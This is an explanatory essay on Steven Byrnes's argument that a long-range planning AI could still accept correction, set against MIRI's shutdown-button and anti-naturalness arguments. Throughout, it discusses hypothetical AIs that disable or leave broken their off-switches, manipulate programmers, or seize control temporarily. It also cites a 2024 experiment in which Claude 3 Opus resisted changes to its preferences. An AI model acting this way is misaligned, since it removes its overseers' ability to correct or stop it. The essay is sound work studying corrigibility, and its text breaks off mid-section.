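# Steven Byrnes's "Consequentialism &amp; corrigibility": can an AI that plans for the future also accept correction?

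## Corrigibility and the MIRI arguments that the post answers

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* is a short essay about whether a machine can plan far into the future and still let people correct it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, posted it in December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI do what people intend. He was answering an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, and especially from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

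Byrnes focuses on an agent that has only future-state preferences, meaning that it ranks each plan by the state of the world after the plan is over, typically long after. He calls this agent a pure consequentialist, using the term for how a machine chooses rather than for the ethical view about what makes acts right. MIRI's researchers had spent years studying why such an agent would resist correction, and Byrnes takes much of their answer for granted.

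### What "corrigible" means

The technical sense of "corrigibility" comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. The agent does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as an off-switch breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least tell someone. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds other machines, so any new agent it makes must be corrigible too.

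MIRI researchers wanted AI to accept correction because they doubted that anyone could specify a very capable AI's goals correctly on the first try. Programmers can stop and edit today's software as they like, but a system able to foresee the edit might act to prevent it.

To get a grip on the problem they shrank it to a single button. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, and it picks whatever action has the highest expected number. The programmers have two such functions in hand, one for normal work (which may contain mistakes) and one that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

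1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands as well.
5. Otherwise it gets on with its normal work.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five. They also did not plan to put this button in real machines. They reasoned that shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and that people who cannot understand it are unlikely to manage subtler forms.

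### Why the off-switch is in danger

The stock example in this literature is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects to make 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 paperclips. If it disables the switch, it makes one fewer paperclip but removes the risk, for a total of 999, so it disables the switch.

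The AI needs no survival instinct to reach this result, and it would reach the same result if its goal were curing patients instead of making paperclips. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, serve very different goals. Even an AI that fully understands that its programmers meant to give it some other goal would resist the change, because it scores the change by its current goal, and by that standard the change is a loss.

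One obvious patch is to reward the AI for shutting down, by giving it *c* points for obeying the button, on the same scale as the paperclips. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 700 + 0.3*c*, which beats 999 only if *c* is above roughly 996.7. But if *c* is above 1,000, the AI does better by making sure that somebody switches it off. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They rate the second failure as potentially very dangerous, since an AI that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it. Only a narrow range of values avoids both failures, and it shrinks towards exactly 1,000 as interfering with the button gets easier. The range also moves when the AI's circumstances change. If *c* is set within the safe range and the AI later acquires a fortune, it again has a reason to stop its owners from using the switch.

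Another patch is to penalize the AI for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this on principle. The penalty leaves the AI's incentive to do these things in place, and gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that the definition of "deception" misses. They would rather not build an AI that runs such a search, even if the search fails.

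### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had a cleverer idea, known as utility indifference. The designer fixes no single payment. Instead, a formula sets a separate payment for every action the AI considers:

*compensation = what the AI expects from the action if nobody presses − what it expects from the action if somebody does*

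In the paperclip example, if the AI leaves the switch alone, it expects 1,000 paperclips when nobody presses it, and no paperclips plus a compensation of 1,000 when somebody does. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 1,000 whatever the chance of a press, while disabling it is still worth 999. The AI now leaves the switch alone, and it would not give up any fraction of a paperclip to make a press more or less likely.

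Then the switch breaks, and mending it uses up one paperclip. The AI can expect 999 if it mends the switch, whether or not someone presses the button, and 1,000 if it doesn't, so it leaves the switch broken. Making the shutdown function harsher doesn't help, because the compensation rises to cancel any loss the AI would suffer by failing to shut down. Soares and colleagues describe the same problem on a building site, where an AI writing the control software for heavy machinery would make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button.

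This failure is specific to the variant they worked out in the paper. They report that Armstrong's own version avoids it, but an agent of that kind acts as if it held false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles.

Their variant also has an odder flaw. The AI loses nothing when the button is pressed, so it plans as though that will never happen. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points on heads and none on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points. But the AI could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay up only if the coin landed heads, and because the AI considers only the cases where the button stays up, it values building the arm at 10 points. It will arrange its own shutdown after any bad news, as though this made bad news less likely.

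Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might deal with the arm. They were less hopeful about the broken switch, because an AI that behaves exactly like a paperclip maximiser until the button is pressed (requirement 5) cannot also give up paperclips to keep the button working (requirement 4). They left open how much it should give up. Telling it to do "whatever it takes" would not work, since it might pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

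An AI might accept correction if, instead of having a fixed goal, it wanted whatever its overseer wants but was unsure what that is. It would then treat the overseer reaching for the off switch as evidence that it had gone wrong. MIRI argued in an article from about 2017, *Problem of fully updated deference*, that such an AI would do even better by studying the overseer until it had learned everything it could. It would then have no further reason to defer, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown now. If its final conclusion about the overseer is wrong, people will again have a machine with a settled goal that they want to change.

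### Why suppose a utility function in the first place?

All these failures arise in agents that maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains why he thinks that avoiding them by building another kind of agent is harder than it sounds.

Yudkowsky's first example is a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The customer then accepts two free trades, from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. Yudkowsky connects the wasted penny to the fact that no set of scores for the three toppings can reproduce the customer's preferences. With any consistent ranking, the customer would not have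 wasted the penny.

He extends this to choices under uncertainty with an adapted version of the Allais paradox, a well-known psychology experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the person must first win a coin toss to get either option. Yudkowsky imagines a dial that selects the gamble and is initially set to the $1 million. Before the toss, a person with both preferences pays a penny to turn the dial to the $5 million gamble. If they win the toss, they face the first choice again and pay a second penny to turn the dial back.

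According to these coherence arguments, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will do worse by its own standards. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the arguments don't determine what an agent should want or show that it has explicit numbers stored inside it. He also admits that his examples are informal arguments that a theorem should exist, that the actual theorems are elsewhere, and that perfect coherence usually takes more computation than anyone has. He uses the arguments to support a default expectation that a machine will look to people like a maximiser of expected utility if it is so capable that they can't catch it wasting the things it cares about.

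That alone does not imply that an AI would sabotage its off-switch. Its utility function would also have to be about something like the final number of paperclips, and Byrnes would object that the pizza story assumes the customer cares which pizza he ends up with.

### Correction as something "anti-natural"

People at MIRI also make a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular formula. It appears in a long written conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, which MIRI published that November as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*. Byrnes's post followed a month later.

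Ngo suggested that "obedience" might be as natural a goal for a mind as paperclips. He expected that training an AI on a lot of data that rewards obedience would produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong would be a decent start. Yudkowsky replied that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. An agent that searches for whatever achieves the goal can work out that behaviour as it goes, whereas a rulebook that achieved as much would need an unmanageable number of rules for particular cases. Ngo later asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, and Yudkowsky compared this to asking for "nonwet water". In his view, a plan is inherently a path to some outcome, and the danger comes from how powerful the search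 for such paths is, whatever kind of machine does it.

Nate Soares, who was moderating, offered the analogy that Yudkowsky liked best. A plan powerful enough to force history into a narrow band of outcomes has to stay on target when circumstances change, just as a laser aimed at something small and distant must refocus in fog and get around mirrors. People shutting the AI down or changing its goals are further obstacles to the plan, like more fog or another mirror. A corrigible AI would therefore need a plan that overcomes nearly every disturbance but gives way to a few because humans caused them. Yudkowsky said the analogy conveyed why he regards corrigibility as "anticonvergent / anticoherent", meaning that powerful planning actively works against it.

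Both men put this forward as a default. They said that someone who understood minds deeply enough could build one that accepts correction exactly where it should, just as that person could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. They worry that nobody will have that understanding in time. (Yudkowsky also asked readers not to treat any one of these points as his "main" argument.) Ngo was unconvinced that the abstraction fits the first systems that matter. Humans are the most capable planners around, and they depart from pure consequentialism in many ways that vary with their upbringing, so an AI somewhat above human level might also depart from it in ways that its training encouraged. Yudkowsky thought that such departures already begin to fade in people of John von Neumann's ability, and that an AI would need to be well beyond human level to be of much use in preventing disaster.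 Much of the disagreement is about how capable an AI must be to help prevent disaster, which depends on what the world needs from AI as much as on how minds work.

Four years later Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter note *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving hard problems takes an agent that finds strategies nobody anticipated and goes around obstacles instead of giving up. To such an agent, a programmer's safeguard is another obstacle, and the habits of thought that overcome the others will tend to overcome this one. Designers can build in an exception, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be fragile, and they think that pushing hard for both great capability and great corrigibility will probably break at least one of them. They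 also worry that an AI that merely learns to act corrigibly may acquire a rough substitute for corrigibility that looks right in tests but fails once the AI is much more capable.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints at length resources that mention a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences. The resources treat this as the result that informed people had long predicted. A commenter on the post objected that a follow-up study had found that models of about equal ability mostly did not behave this way, which is hard to reconcile with a pull toward resisting correction that is supposed to grow with intelligence. The commenter also complained that MIRI's side counts such results when they fit the theory and, when they don't, says that the theory was only ever about superintelligence. That seems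 a fair criticism of how MIRI's side uses the experiments, but it leaves the laser argument largely unaffected because that argument never relied on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the shutdown button problem more weight. MIRI ran workshops on it with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. They argue that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, some simple version of it should have turned up in toy models like these. They concede that the search has been small, with far less effort than physicists have put into string theory.

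## Byrnes's argument and his sketch of a correctable planner

As Byrnes understood it, MIRI had been looking for a utility function over future states that would make an AI corrigible, though some readers disputed this account. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he suspected that the search had gone so badly because no such function exists. He would keep the long-range planner and also give it some preferences that are not about future states.

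### What a preference can be about

Future-state preferences depend only on the world after a plan is over, typically long after, but other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes gives the examples of liking to tell people what is on one's mind and preferring to hold a fork in the left hand. No ranking of the world at some later date can express these preferences.

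Future-state preferences must concern times long after the agent acts, but the exact date doesn't matter. An agent that cares what the universe is like in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD still has only future-state preferences, so long as the period in which it acts counts for little. The dangerous behaviour fades as the date gets closer. An agent that cares about the world ten years from now will almost certainly seek power, whatever it wants the world to look like. An agent that cares only about the next five seconds, and picks new preferences every five seconds, has much less use for power. Byrnes also imagines an AI that tries to maximise the long-term number of paperclips at 4:30 pm, minimise it at 4:31 and maximise it again at 4:32. It is technically a consequentialist at each moment, but nobody would intuitively think of it as one.

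In the original version of the post, Byrnes contrasted future-state preferences with "preferences over trajectories", a trajectory being a whole course of events. He meant the term to cover every preference, even a rule against turning left at this moment, because one can rank all the trajectories in which the agent turns left equal last and all the others equal first. Commenters read the term in other ways, and one argued that preferences over trajectories are the purest form of consequentialism. Byrnes kept his claim but changed the wording to "other kinds of preferences", which he considered equally correct and easier to teach. For example, he had called being able to turn off the AI "a trajectory-kind-of-thing", and he now calls it "not a future-state-kind-of-thing".

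### The customer who likes to watch the waiter run

In Yudkowsky's money pump, a customer pays a penny for three trades that bring him back to the pizza he started with. Byrnes points out that this is a waste only if the customer cares which pizza he ends up eating. If he has no preference about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he has bought three trips for a penny, which Byrnes calls cheap entertainment. An onlooker would see the same trades in both cases.

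If the utility function depends only on how the evening ends, the trades are a loss whenever pennies have value, because the customer ends up with a mushroom slice either way but has one penny less if he trades. A function that depends on the whole evening can also include a value for each trip to the kitchen. If a trip is worth more than a third of a penny to the customer, he should make the trades.

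Byrnes took the general point from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who had made it in 2018. Take any behaviour you like, such as that of a robot that wiggles its arm in every situation and does nothing else. Now give a number to every possible history of the universe:

*U(history) = 1 if everything the robot does in it fits that behaviour, and 0 if not*

The robot always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it is a perfect maximiser of *U*. It never wastes anything it cares about, because according to *U* it cares only about wiggling its arm. A similar utility function can be written for the pizza customer, and for an AI that shuts down whenever someone asks it to. If preferences may be about whole histories, every behaviour is coherent, so the coherence arguments constrain behaviour only once we assume what the preferences are about. Byrnes put this more bluntly in *Foom & Doom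 2* (2025), where he writes that Yudkowsky's argument begs the question, because it assumes pure future-state preferences while arguing for them.

*U* only describes the behaviour and attaches a number to it. It doesn't show how to build a corrigible AI or how likely anyone is to end up with one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes advanced AI towards being goal-directed, meaning that the AI consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Byrnes can accept that this push exists, because he strongly expects a superintelligent AI to have some future-state preferences, and his argument requires only that it could also have other kinds.

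Byrnes is thinking of a planning agent, a program that searches through possible plans, and by its "preference" he means whatever the search optimises for. Shah's construction instead infers preferences from behaviour. On Byrnes's view, there is a fact about what the AI prefers, even though an outsider could describe the same behaviour with many different utility functions.

### "Remain" in control and "wind up" in control

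Byrnes suggests adding the preference "the humans will remain in control". One commenter objected that this is a statement about the future, just like "there will be lots of paperclips", so an AI that pursues it is still a consequentialist. Byrnes replied by comparing his wording with "the humans will eventually wind up in control".

An AI that wants people to wind up in control could take control from them now, do as it likes for fifty years, then hand control back and still get everything it wanted. The same plan does badly on "the humans will remain in control" because people lack control for those fifty years, and returning it at the end doesn't make up for that. Byrnes concludes that "remain", unlike "wind up", can't be reduced to a ranking of states of the world long after the plan is over.

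This is also why he thinks future-state preferences are a bad fit for an off-switch. People want to be able to turn the AI off while it is working, but an AI that cares only about the distant future would let them do so only if that served the future it prefers. He adds that if people care about things other than future states, it is foolish to build AIs that care only about future states.

Byrnes's planner relies on the concept "remain in control", which is vague, but he thinks people use concepts like it all the time. His example is "going to the football game", which covers what a person is doing now, what they will do later, and what they expect to happen during and after the game. People can tell whether a plan fits this concept without a formula, and he expects future AIs to be able to do the same.

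### How the planner chooses

Byrnes's design is for a corrigible paperclip maximiser, and he calls it "obviously-stripped-down". It works like this:

1. The AI considers different possible plans.
2. It judges how well each plan matches the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe".
3. It judges how well each plan matches the concept "the humans will remain in control".
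4. It combines the two scores, perhaps in a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

The sketch assumes that programmers write the search and that the AI learns the concepts the search uses. Byrnes compares this to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, whose human-written search uses a learned model of the game and learned estimates of how well things are going. He concedes that the sketch would look pretty nonsensical to someone who expects planning to emerge during training, in which case designers may have little control over what the planner looks for.

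Some numbers make it easier to see how the choice works. They are an illustration and do not appear in Byrnes's post. Suppose the AI is considering three plans and scores each from 0 to 1 on both concepts:

| Plan | Lots of paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: seize control and return it later | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: run a factory under supervision | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
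| C: do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the AI runs the supervised factory (Plan B). Let *w* be the weight on control, which leaves 1 − *w* for paperclips. Plan A then scores 1 − *w*, Plan B scores 0.6 + 0.35*w*, and Plan C scores *w*. Plan B wins when *w* is between about 0.30 and 0.92. Below that range the AI seizes control, and above it the AI sits idle. The range is this wide only because of the scores in the table, and critics later questioned Byrnes about whether any weighting would be both safe and useful.

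Suppose the control concept is instead "the humans will ultimately wind up in control". Plan A hands control back in the end, so assume it also scores 0.95 on this concept, the same as Plan B. Plan A's average is then 1 − 0.05*w*, which is higher than Plan B's at every weight below 1. If Plan C still scores 1.0, raising *w* above about 0.95 makes the AI switch from seizing control to doing nothing, so no weight makes it choose the supervised factory. In this example, the choice of concept matters more than the choice of weight.

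Byrnes also allows for "something more complicated" than an average. With the original control scores, the AI could multiply each plan's two numbers, which gives 0.57 for Plan B and zero for the others. Or it could throw out every plan that scores below 0.9 on control and take whichever remaining plan makes the most paperclips, which is again Plan B.

### Where the two concepts would come from

Byrnes raises three objections to his own sketch. He finds the hardest to answer is that it's unclear how an AI would learn a concept as abstract as "the humans will remain in control", or what would happen in strange situations where the concept breaks down.

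Byrnes expects the AI to learn concepts much as people do, from books or YouTube videos, presumably by learning to predict what comes next. Its programmers would then have to find the right concept among the many unlabelled patterns it had learned, probably using labelled examples. For strange situations, he suggests that the AI could notice when the associations that make up a concept start to conflict, and then lower the plan's score or ask a person what they want.

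In the comments, Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with Sally and Ahmed, who work for the same rainforest advocacy group and both sincerely want to save the rainforest. Suppose someone asks them whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving it, or whether razing the forest and running an atom-by-atom simulation of it would. They will presumably give different answers, and one of them might eventually do something for the shared goal that the other strongly opposes. Similarly, an AI whose idea of "control" differed slightly from its owners' could act on that idea in ways they strongly oppose.

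He was replying to a commenter who had a worse worry, that if the AI contains a recogniser for corrigible plans, the part of it that makes plans might look for ways to fool the recogniser. Byrnes answers that Sally has no rainforest detector outside her own head to fool. She judges a plan by its details as she understands them, and she would refuse a machine that merely made her believe the forest was safe. His answer assumes that Sally also wants to go on wanting to save the rainforest, and designers would have to give the AI the same attitude. Even then, they would still face the problem of Sally and Ahmed's different answers.

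Byrnes calls this "a very important and hard and open question" and doesn't claim to have solved it. He says only that he knows of no argument that the problem dooms the approach. He also wouldn't bet his life that "the humans will remain in control" is the right concept, even if an AI could learn it properly. He suggests that designers should perhaps combine it with others, such as "I'm being helpful" or "I'm behaving in a way that my programmers intended". He thinks the latter would presumably also produce corrigibility in the stronger and vaguer sense used by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

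He has no mathematical theory of such concepts either, and says that nobody does. He adds that he wouldn't publish one if he had it, because he thinks the information could be dangerous. He points to human brains, which already use such concepts, as evidence that a machine could too. This is good evidence that it is possible, but it offers little help in building such a machine.

### Self-modification and the price of staying correctable

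Another objection is that the AI might rewrite itself to be incorrigible, or build an incorrigible successor. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable AI would presumably do this only as part of a plan, and that it would reject such a plan because it would score very poorly on "the humans will remain in control". The AI would protect people's ability to correct it in the same way that a paperclip maximiser protects its goal.

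If this works, it would also solve the problem of the broken off-switch, which utility indifference could not solve. Byrnes's AI would give a plan that left the switch broken a lower score for control, and with enough weight on that score it would choose to repair the switch. He admits that his reply covers only deliberate changes. An AI might also stop being corrigible by accident, without ever considering a plan to do so, and he has no answer to that except to say he is hopeful.

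The remaining objection Byrnes considers is that an AI with mixed preferences may be much less capable than a pure consequentialist, in which case people may build the pure consequentialist instead. He says his AI could still brainstorm, invent things, debug its own source code and carry out brilliant long-term plans with no human in the loop. He points out that humans also have mixed preferences and have still invented "rocket engines and jello shots".

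Byrnes grants that an AI which cares only about paperclips will make more of them than his correctable planner. In the example above, choosing the supervised factory over seizing control lowers the paperclip score from 1.0 to 0.6. He regards this as a fact about the world rather than a flaw in the design, since any AI that cares about people gives up some useful options. For instance, an AI trying to maximise human flourishing can't remove all the oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its self-replicating factories from rusting. He is more worried about the details missing from his sketch. To make the AI's learned concepts reliable, designers might have to keep people in the loop or make the AI very cautious, which could make it much less capable.

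In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes returned to the idea that pure consequentialists would outcompete everything else. He mainly expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks it could get there and stay there without being a pure consequentialist. John von Neumann had mixed preferences like everyone else, and Byrnes is confident that an AI comparable to a million sped-up, telepathic copies of him could prevent any rival from ever coming into existence. He may well be right about the AI's power, but that power would make "the humans will remain in control" harder to satisfy. A plan to shut out every rival forever would also have to score well on that concept, which would depend on how much say people kept over the AI.

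### What Byrnes claims for the sketch

Byrnes described himself as "stuck in the middle" between two views. He read Yudkowsky as expecting powerful AIs to decide everything by their preferences about future states. Others expected powerful AI to have no such preferences. Byrnes put enthusiasts for GPT-3, then a leading language model, in this second group, and perhaps Richard Ngo. The group also included a commenter who argued that an AI built as stateless software would be corrigible almost by default, because it would have no external world to optimise.

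Byrnes sides with Yudkowsky against this group. He agrees that systems like GPT-3 can do many neat things, but he argues that sooner or later somebody will build a dangerous consequentialist AI, and he wants a safe AI powerful enough to help solve that problem. Such an AI would have to come up with original ideas in alignment research or invent powerful new technologies. He thinks this requires reasoning explicitly from ends to means, and finding and pursuing new intermediate goals on its own. He later added a note to the post saying he joins Yudkowsky in "roundly criticizing" people who think an AI with human-level general abilities could do without preferences about the distant future.

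The sketch is meant to show that a planner of this kind could have other preferences as well. A commenter later attacked it as far too abstract and told Byrnes to write it in mathematics. Byrnes replied that the commenter had mistaken the post for a plan he expected to work. He had offered it as a "rebuttal to an argument that this line of research is fundamentally doomed". He compared the situation to a dispute about the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If someone argues that a certain type of strategy can never prove it, another person can find a hole in that argument without knowing how to carry out the strategy, and can still accept that a better argument against the strategy may turn up.

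The sketch supports that modest claim better than it would support a claim to have solved corrigibility. In the same exchange, Byrnes said he was somewhat more sceptical of this research direction than he had been two years earlier. In *Foom & Doom 2* he still thinks that an AI can have mixed preferences, but he expects its motives to come from a reward function, the code that scores how well a learning system is doing. He says nobody yet knows how to write one so that the AI won't try to kill everyone.

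## Does the distinction hold, and did MIRI overlook it?

Byrnes's argument in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* depends on a distinction between caring how the world ends up and caring what happens on the way there. In the comments, some readers thought he had drawn this distinction in the wrong place. Others thought MIRI had never limited itself to future states. If so, his explanation of why MIRI's search failed would not hold.

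### The logbook

One commenter pointed out that states of the world contain records of the past. If a logbook recorded every event as it happened, an AI that cared only about the book's contents a century from now would have a future-state preference by Byrnes's definition. But as long as the book was accurate, that preference could depend on anything that happened in between. The AI might prefer a book with no record of people losing control, and a fifty-year takeover would leave such a record even if the AI handed control back afterwards. The commenter admitted that this works only if the records are reliable, but thought the world holds too many records for anyone to falsify them all consistently and in secret.

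Byrnes replied with two limiting cases. If the AI can hack the logbook, it will do so and then behave like any other agent with preferences about future states. If nobody can tamper with it, he finds it more helpful to say that the AI has preferences about whole histories, and that the logbook is a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences.

Real records fall between these cases, and Byrnes's argument seems stronger for them. An AI that cares about the event itself gains nothing from forgery, but one that cares about the record will weigh what it would give up by behaving well against the effort of forging an entry. Forgery takes less effort as the AI gets more capable, and the AI has to falsify only the records that its preference mentions, which may be a single book.

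Byrnes also conceded that any ranking of histories up to a given moment is equivalent to some ranking of states at that moment, because the basic laws of physics are reversible. The exact arrangement of every atom at midnight on 1 January 2050 fixes everything that happened before, so a preference for telling the truth right now becomes an "unfathomably complicated preference" about where the atoms are in 2050. He called the equivalence an irrelevant technicality, because an agent with such a preference would not look like a goal-seeker at all.

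Still, Byrnes softened his claim after the post, where he was tempted to declare future-state preferences fundamentally opposed to corrigibility. In the comments he said only that there may be no *realistically definable* utility function over future states that produces corrigibility. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but logic alone can't settle it, because it is about which preferences people can write down or train into a machine.

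The same commenter also complained that what counts as a "state" depends on how finely one divides time. A pupil planning a school day treats history class as a single state, while someone thinking about what the class teaches treats the Iron Age and the 21st century as separate states. The commenter preferred to talk about "outcomes", which can include as much of the past as a judgement requires, and thought it was a mistake to exclude corrigibility from them. Byrnes can accept fuzzy boundaries, because he cares about the degree to which a set of preferences makes an agent act like a stereotypical goal-seeker.

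### What would happen if someone pressed

On most days nobody tries to turn the AI off, so whether people *could* have done so depends on what would have happened if they had tried. Another commenter argued that this is a fact about counterfactuals, and that no actual course of events contains it.

Byrnes tried to capture it with a ranking. The best case is that he doesn't press the switch, the next best is that he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter replied that an AI with this ranking would care whether he pressed, and so would have a reason to stop him. If the ranking put "pressed, then off" at the top, the AI would have a reason to make him press. Either way it rewards a coincidence between the press and the shutdown, when people want the press to *cause* the shutdown. (The two were partly at cross purposes, because Byrnes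 was describing what the human wants and the commenter was describing what the AI would want.)

The commenter offered a formal test. Let π be a policy, meaning everything the AI would do in every situation it might face, and let *d*(π) be the trajectory that results from running it. A utility function *u* over policies is consequentialist in this commenter's sense if some function *v* over trajectories satisfies

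*u*(π) = *v*(*d*(π))

so that the policy's score depends only on what running it brings about. A wish for a robot to wiggle its arm passes the test. A wish for one particular number inside a neural network to be as large as possible fails, because it concerns what the AI is made of.

Two AIs might make paperclips for a year while nobody touches the switch. If someone had pressed it, one would have obeyed and the other would have cut the wire at the last moment. If a trajectory contains only what happens outside the AI, the two have identical trajectories, so no *v* can score the corrigible one higher.

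Byrnes answered that one could score histories from a "God's-eye view" that includes the workings of the AI's own algorithm. The two AIs then differ, because only one of them contains the disposition to cut the wire. The commenter granted that this would secure corrigibility without abandoning consequentialism, but saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose the highest-ranked histories are those in which the AI runs tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. An AI that searches through many strategies, finds that tit-for-tat ranks highest and plays it is running a search that imitates tit-for-tat, rather than running tit-for-tat itself.

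Byrnes called the exchange "a big tangent" about terminology and wrote that the concept in his own sketch would involve causality, counterfactuals and self-reference anyway. That seems right, since "in control" is already a counterfactual notion in ordinary speech. A passenger is not in control of a car just because it happens to be going where she wants. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for Byrnes's original word, "trajectories", than for his planner, and it gave him a good reason to switch to "other kinds of preferences".

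Others have tried to build the counterfactual directly into the AI's objective. The LessWrong post *Stop button* defines the AI's utility from two imagined cases, one in which a person tries to press the button and one in which nobody does. The aim is for the AI to respect either choice and have no motive to influence it. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* extends this from a single button to richer kinds of control by rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want, whatever that is, and what happens. Both proposals depend heavily on the AI's model of what people would do in situations that never arise.

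Whether to call such preferences "consequentialist" depends largely on what counts as a consequence, a question that game theorists have also faced. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* gives an example in which a person's preferences depend on whether Barbara would have started shouting in a situation that never comes about. That person is a consequentialist only if consequences include what Barbara would have done, as well as what people actually do.

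### Most trajectory preferences are not safe ones

The commenter who raised the counterfactual objection also cited work by Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, as showing that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. If so, moving away from preferences over future states could make things worse.

The result comes from *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments* (Turner, 2021). An agent watches a small black-and-white picture and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes the picture. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it stays alive and can keep flipping pixels.

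Turner takes any utility function and shuffles its numbers among the possible histories. If death leaves one history open and survival leaves *n*, the highest of those *n* + 1 numbers lands on the survivor's side in *n* out of every *n* + 1 shuffles. How strongly this favours survival depends on what the utility function can distinguish. With four pixels and fifty steps, the counts are roughly these:

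| What utility depends on | Open after "death" | Open after survival | Shuffles that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 16 | at least 16 in 17 |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10²⁹ | nearly all |
| The pictures and the agent's own actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | no more than favour death |

The middle row supports the commenter. The effect vanishes in the bottom row, because a "dead" agent can still press its useless buttons in 4⁴⁹ different sequences, and the utility function can prefer any of them. Turner says the best behaviour for a typical function of this kind looks like random twitching. Byrnes meant "trajectory" to cover everything, including the agent's own movements, so the bottom row is closer to what he had in mind.

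Turner's analysis also applies to reversible physics. If an agent could see the complete state of a reversible world, each sequence of actions would lead to a different final state, so its future-state preferences would belong in the bottom row too. But Turner notes that reversibility doesn't remove the tendency to seek power if the agent sees only part of the world, as every real agent does.

A commenter on Turner's post described a similar experimental result in chess. Researchers gave a chess program a random score for every position, so the scores didn't indicate which positions were good. The program still played better the further it looked ahead, because the branches with the most available moves were the most likely to contain an extreme score. It therefore tended to choose moves that kept more options open, which is useful in chess whatever the goal.

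None of this predicts what a designed AI would do, since nobody proposes to choose its preferences at random. Another commenter asked whether the results would still hold if simpler utility functions were more likely than complicated ones, and the replies didn't settle it. In 2023 Turner added a note calling the post correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats reward functions as goals and assumes that agents act optimally. The philosopher Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that power serves most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Thorstad, also a philosopher, examines in *What power seeking theorems do not show* how far, if at all, theorems like Turner's bear on the risk to humanity.

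For Byrnes, the lesson is that having preferences that aren't about future states doesn't make an AI safe. Such preferences form an enormous class, most of them useless and many dangerous, so someone has to specify which ones to build into the AI.

### Two attempts to pick one out

Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where length is the time before shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a productive week to an idle week, but has no preference between a week and a year. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is.

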